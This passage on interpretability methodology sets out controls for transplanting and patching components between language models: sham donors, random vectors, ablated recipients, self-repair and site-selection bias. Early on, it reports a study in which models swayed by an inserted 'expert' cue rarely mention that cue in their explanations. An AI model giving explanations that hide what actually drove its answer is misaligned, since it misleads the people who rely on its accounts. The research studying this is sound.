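The easiest control to run is a random change of the same size in the same place. If the transplant changes the recipient's weights or activations by a vector of length 10, the researcher instead adds a random vector of length 10. If the behaviour still appears, a disturbance of that size is enough to produce it, and the component's content doesn't matter.

Beating a random vector is weak evidence, though. In a residual stream with 5,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.014 with any given direction, so it barely affects the directions that later layers use. A component with irrelevant content may do better just because it lies along those directions.

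In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) found an effect that passed this control but failed a stricter one. The study tested whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that encodes which option the expert named, then erased it from a state that the model could read while generating the explanation.

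In Llama-3.2-3B, the erasure moved the prediction for the explanation's first word by 0.28% of the distance that naming another option would have moved it. The effect was tiny but reliably larger than that of a random direction drawn to match the usual variation in the model's states. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the expert had named. (The scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fit compared, so this control was not perfectly matched either.)

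Vectors of equal length can also change the state by very different amounts. Erasing a direction removes only the part of the state that lies along it. From the state (3, 4), erasing (1, 0) removes 3 units, while erasing (0.8, −0.6), which has the same length, removes nothing. In Llama-3.2-1B, one of Eftekharizadeh's interventions passed every test the study had fixed in advance, but it changed the state about three times as much as the scrambled direction did and twelve times as much as the random one. That difference in size could explain the result. Researchers should therefore match controls to the intervention on the size of the change to the state, as well as on vector length.

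### Sham donors

A sham donor goes through the same training as the real one but doesn't learn the behaviour. For the word counter, it could be a fine-tune that ends every answer with a random number. If its component also makes the recipient end answers with numbers, that part of the effect has nothing to do with counting. The numbers should be right only by chance, about 6% of the time if they range from 5 to 20.

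This control rules out the possibility that any component from a similar fine-tune would work. It can mislead if the sham donor has its own effect, as in another of Eftekharizadeh's experiments, where the donor and recipient were two runs of the same model. Eftekharizadeh took internal states from the run in which Qwen3-1.7B answered a question and put them into the run in which it explained the answer. This moved the explanation by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of naming another option. But states from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it almost as much, by 0.189.

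The two effects can be split into a part that any donor would cause and a part that depends on the option:

generic part = (effect with the other option + effect with the original option) / 2

specific part = (effect with the other option − effect with the original option) / 2

The generic part was about 0.19 and the specific part about −0.003. Eftekharizadeh traced the generic part to states pasted onto the wrong tokens. Correcting this with a neutral sentence of equal length, in which the expert reached no conclusion, made both parts indistinguishable from zero.

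The sham version named an option that did not exist. The generic part of its effect was −0.053 (95% interval −0.102 to −0.013), while the specific part was still close to zero. The impossible recommendation disturbed the model without carrying usable information about the option. A researcher who reported only the total effect could have mistaken this disturbance for a transfer.

Eftekharizadeh describes the sham effect as ten times the neutral effect, but this ratio is very uncertain because the test used only 40 questions, the two intervals overlap, and the neutral effect might be zero. The separate estimate of the specific part is more useful because it shows whether the donor's information made any difference.

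### Transplants elsewhere and the reverse transplant

Equal-sized transplants at other positions test whether any part of the donor would help as much. They should come from the same kind of component, such as other attention heads if the original is a head. The comparison also needs to include the untouched recipient, since the chosen component may look good only because the other transplants do damage. Such damage accounted for half of the advantage that Lee and colleagues found for their reasoning layers.

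The outcome can depend on how the researcher scores the behaviour. In an earlier experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh found 24 of 476 components that recovered 91% of a cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. When the score covered the whole sequence instead of one token, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect. The 24 components may still matter, but they differed from random ones much less than the first score suggested.

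Another control is to transplant everything except the component. With weight grafts, this is equivalent to the reverse transplant, because copying the rest of the donor into the recipient gives the same model as putting the recipient's component into the donor. With activation patches, the two can differ because the recipient's weights continue to run after the patch.

If the donor still produces the behaviour without the component, it has another sufficient route. If it doesn't, the component may still only trigger the behaviour rather than compute it.

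Swapping parts between two models fine-tuned from the same base can't show whether the transplanted component needs an ability that both models share. Both keep what they learned before fine-tuning, so if both can count words, every mixture of their parts may be able to count words too.

### Whose mistakes appear?

Mistakes can show whether a transferred behaviour relies on the donor's ability or the recipient's. Suppose the donor counts "well-known" as two words, while the recipient, when asked for a word count, treats it as one. On a question containing this term, the donor outputs 8 and the recipient outputs 7. If the recipient outputs 8 after a weight graft, the grafted component probably contains the donor's counting method. If it outputs 7, the recipient is probably using its own.

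This check needs no further transplant, but it does need prompts on which the two models make different mistakes, and closely related models may have few of these. The donor's error is also weaker evidence when it appears after an activation patch, because the patch may have carried over the finished number. Even a graft might supply only the donor's way of dividing the text into words and leave the recipient to count them.

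In the second design in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, each explanation also predicts a different answer. The study's main model is a small language model with separate modules. One reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. To locate the football, the model has to combine information from both modules.

In the receiving run, Jeff has the football in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor run, Bill has the football in the kitchen. The transplant moves the first module's message from the donor run to the receiving run. The answer "room" would mean that the message had no effect, and "kitchen" would mean that it contained the donor's finished answer. "Hospital" would mean that the second module combined the message with its own information. Across 2,048 cases, the model gave the combined answer 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% without the transplant.

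The study used five controls:

- Returning the module's own message changed none of the 2,048 answers, so the procedure itself had no effect.
- Inserting the donor's message at a point where no later step reads it also changed nothing.
- Random changes of equal size rarely produced the combined answer. In two models with an extra route between the modules, the random changes moved 3 and 2 of 512 outputs to it, while the donor's message moved 76 and 134.
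- A donor with the same facts in a different order tests whether order has an effect of its own. In models with less training, it changed 13 to 32 of 128 answers, because the modules favour the last matching fact.
- A donor that differs only in facts irrelevant to the question tests whether unrelated content can change the answer.

Because of the order effect, some changes in those less-trained models may not come from the meaning of the message. But this effect doesn't explain why the main models so consistently gave the one answer that combines both runs.

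The models with less training gave the correct combined answer in only 1,371 of 2,048 cases. But at least 537 of the 677 misses were the same wrong answers that the model gave when it read the combined facts as ordinary input. Most of the misses therefore came from the second module's usual errors, not from a failure to transplant the message.

The study also tried the method on four networks whose design determined where the answer had to be computed, and the method identified the right place in all 4,096 cases. This check matters because a test that always pointed to the receiving module would have given the same result on the main models. It is less clear how well the method works in ordinary language models, which have many routes between their parts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a similar transplant raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

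Testing several recipients can rule out a result that is peculiar to one of them. But if ten recipients are fine-tunes of the same base and can all count words, ten successes provide little more evidence than one about whether the component needs that ability. Recipients that differ in their ability to count words would be more useful.

### A recipient that cannot count

The most direct test uses a recipient that shares the donor's coordinates but can't count words. One way to make such a recipient is ablation, which removes a part or replaces its output with something uninformative. For the word-counting example, the procedure is:

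1. Ask the recipient to count the words in a set of questions, without a transplant. Suppose it gets 90% right.
2. Ablate the parts that do the counting until its answers are no better than chance.
3. Ask it to repeat a number from the prompt, to check that it can still print numbers. Also ask for the third word of a question, to check that it can still tell words apart.
4. Insert the donor's component and measure the original behaviour.

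| What the component does | Normal recipient | Recipient that cannot count |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and writes the number itself | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Triggers the recipient's ability to count | 0.9 | 0 |
| Writes the number, but relies on the recipient's counter | 0.9 | 0 |

The self-contained mechanism still scores 0.9 and the trigger scores 0, so this control separates the two cases that had identical rows before. It can't distinguish a trigger from a component that supplies a missing step. To tell those apart, the researcher can ask the normal recipient to end its answers with the number of words in the question. If the recipient can do this, the component may only be a trigger. If it can count but can't produce the full behaviour even with clear instructions and examples, the component probably completes a mechanism that uses the recipient's counter.

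The checks in step 3 are essential because a self-contained counter will score 0 and look like a trigger if the ablation also stops the model from printing numbers or removes the word boundaries that the counter needs as input. A stronger check of the output path is to patch a finished count from the donor into a late layer and see whether the recipient prints it. The researcher should also ablate equally large parts that have nothing to do with counting. The transplant should still score about 0.9 in that recipient, whichever explanation is right.

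Removing the recipient's counting ability in stages gives better evidence than a single comparison. Suppose four versions of the recipient count correctly 90%, 60%, 30% and 0% of the time, but all repeat numbers equally well. A trigger's score should fall roughly with counting accuracy, to 0.6, 0.3 and 0, while a self-contained counter's score should stay near 0.9. A steady decline would be hard to explain by a broken output path.

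Using an earlier checkpoint of the recipient, from before it learned to count, avoids the damage of ablation, and a model that never learned the ability is less likely to have a hidden backup. But an early checkpoint lacks many other abilities, and its coordinates may still be changing. Dahiya and Blondin did this kind of transplant when they grafted a trained attention head into early Pythia checkpoints. Its partial success could reflect missing support, a change of coordinates, or both. Another component that works in both checkpoints would be a useful positive control.

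A less destructive control leaves the recipient's ability in place but changes the value it produces. For example, if the question has seven words, the researcher can replace the recipient's internal count with twelve. The answer should still be 7 if the transferred component is self-contained, but 12 if it is a trigger. Because both are well-formed answers, the researcher won't mistake a broken output path for a trigger. This control requires knowing where the recipient stores its count.

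*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* reports a similar test in models where the sending and receiving modules both had the facts needed for the answer. Changing the receiver's copy of the facts changed the answer to match in 4,578 of 4,650 trials, while changing the sender's copy left the answer unchanged in 4,626. The receiver was evidently computing the answer, even though the sender could have done so. In another model, training made the receiver's facts useless, so only the sender could learn to answer. That model's answer followed the sender's copy in 1,168 of 1,171 trials and the receiver's in none.

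### How self-repair hides support

An ability can be difficult to remove because later parts of a network may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model as it completed factual statements.

They measured each layer's importance in two ways: how much its output directly added to the score of the most likely next token, and how much that score fell when they replaced the output with the layer's output on a different prompt. The fall should usually be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers may also depend on the original output, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

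Replacing the output of attention layer 18 in one example made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the top token also lowered it less. The model had not been trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training and would have trained it to develop backups.

Suppose the removed layer added 5 to the right answer's score. After the removal, a later attention layer raises its contribution from 1 to 3, and an MLP that subtracted 3 now subtracts only 2. The score falls by 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the drop understates the layer's direct contribution by more than half.

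Later work suggests that not all of this is active repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to normalization. For example, dividing a final state of (4, 3) by its length, 5, makes the first number 0.8. Removing a layer that supplied 2 of the 4 leaves (2, 3), which has a length of about 3.6. The first number is then 0.55 after normalization, whereas dividing by 5 would have given 0.40. The rescaling makes up part of the loss without any other component taking over the removed layer's role.

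*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also argues that some apparent repair comes from parts that already oppose the answer in the intact model, and oppose it less once their target is removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both this effect and a contribution from backups in Pythia-410M. As the study removed ten heads that retrieve information, one at a time, the backup response increased and the opposition fell almost to zero.

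The distinction matters for the recipient that is supposed to be unable to count. If other parts only weaken their opposition after the ablation, the removed part just looks less important than it was. But if a backup takes over, the recipient can still count. A trigger would then score 0.9 and be mistaken for a self-contained mechanism, even though the support is spread over at least two parts of the recipient. Asking the recipient to count after the ablation should reveal most backups, though the transplant might activate one that a direct request does not.

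Searching for backups after removing the main parts also helps. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Scoring heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model ranked a backup above another head only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scoring them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised this to 94%. In the toy example, removing either of the two counters alone leaves the trigger's score at 0.9, but removing both brings it to 0.

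A single removal can be misleading, as the workspace models with an extra route show. A donor's message sent through the workspace produced 76 and 134 new combined answers in these models, yet they lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the workspace was switched off. The removal alone would suggest that they hardly used the workspace.

### Choosing the site

If a researcher tests enough sites, a transplant that does nothing can look successful at one of them. Suppose none of 100 sites has any effect, and each measured gain has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the largest measured gain will be about 12.5 points on average. The same site should gain about 0 on new prompts.

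Selection also exaggerates real effects. If the true gains at the 100 sites vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation, the best measured gain will average about 17.7 points, while the true gain at that site will average half that. Choosing the site, strength and number of components on one set of prompts and reporting the result on another avoids this bias.

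In Eftekharizadeh's study, for example, erasing the fitted direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.0018 (interval 0.0003 to 0.0035) on the data used to settle the design, but −0.0006 (interval −0.0013 to 0.0001) on the test data. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how well it encoded the expert's option, not by the effect of intervening there. This avoids one source of inflation, but it may favour a layer where the information is encoded but not used.

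If there isn't enough data to set some aside, the researcher can repeat the whole search with a sham donor and compare the best real result with the best sham result. Comparing the best real result with the average sham result would unfairly favour the real transplant, because only the real transplant would have benefited from the search.

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) took more care over selection than most transplant studies do, comparing five sites in a pilot and fixing the criteria for success before the main test. Xun studied a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that answers questions about cause and effect. On some problems, the model follows a misleading correlation even though its internal states encode the causal structure.

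In the main test, Xun took a matching run in which the model did not suppress the causal structure and copied its states from layers 2 and 3 at the tokens that present the evidence. This restored 89% of the behavioural shift on average. The recovery was 0.56 higher than when states were copied at other tokens in the same layers (97.5% interval 0.39 to 0.73), so it depended on which tokens received the copied states.

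The 89% comes from the 48 of 608 problems that met the study's criteria. Achieving it also required the matching run, which someone with only the original problem would not have. Xun's attempts to manage without that run failed. A detector meant to signal when to intervene never did so in 2,400 outputs on problems where the model needed help. When Xun dropped the detector and added a direction calculated for each prompt, the model's bias fell from 0.38 to 0.26, still far above the target of 0.08.

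The transplant is good evidence that the later layers can produce the right behaviour when they receive suitable states. It is weaker evidence of a localized mechanism because, like any activation patch, it carried over the results of the donor run's earlier computation. Xun's later failures also show that a researcher can know where to intervene without knowing how to produce suitable states.

### From results to readings

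The table lists combinations of results and the interpretation that best fits each one. It assumes that the component gave a high recovery score in the normal recipient and that this result held on new prompts.

| Further results | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| A sham donor or a random change works about as well | The effect is generic and does not depend on the behaviour-specific content |
| Several equal-sized transplants from elsewhere in the donor work about as well | The skill is spread through the donor, or the recipient is easy to improve |
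| The donor keeps the behaviour when it receives the recipient's component | The donor has another sufficient route |
| The transplant fails in a recipient without the supporting ability, and the normal recipient can show the behaviour on request | The component is a trigger |
| The transplant fails in a recipient without the supporting ability, and the normal recipient cannot show the behaviour on request | The component completes a mechanism that relies on the recipient |
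| The transplant works without the supporting ability, and the donor's characteristic errors appear | The component is a localized mechanism |
| The transplant works after the ablation, but the recipient's characteristic errors appear | The recipient probably still has the ability, perhaps through a backup |
| The transplant fails, and the ablated recipient also fails the checks on its inputs or output path | The test is inconclusive |

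Several readings can be partly true at once. For example, if the recovery score falls from 1.0 to 0.4 when the recipient loses its ability to count, the component may do some counting itself but work better with support from the recipient.

A researcher with a modest budget could start with five controls:

1. Divide the prompts before the search, choose the component on one part and report the result on the other.
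2. Train one sham donor on similar data without the behaviour, and transplant its component in the same way.
3. Transplant about five other components of the same size and kind, and include the untouched recipient in the comparison.
4. Put the recipient's component into the donor, and check that the donor's other abilities survive.
5. Ask the untouched recipient to show the behaviour, then compare its errors with those of the donor and the transplanted recipient.

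Only the sham donor needs extra training. If the recipient already shows the behaviour on request, the next test worth running uses a recipient that lacks the supporting ability. Until that test is done, the results support the claim that the component is sufficient in this recipient, but not the claim that it contains the mechanism.
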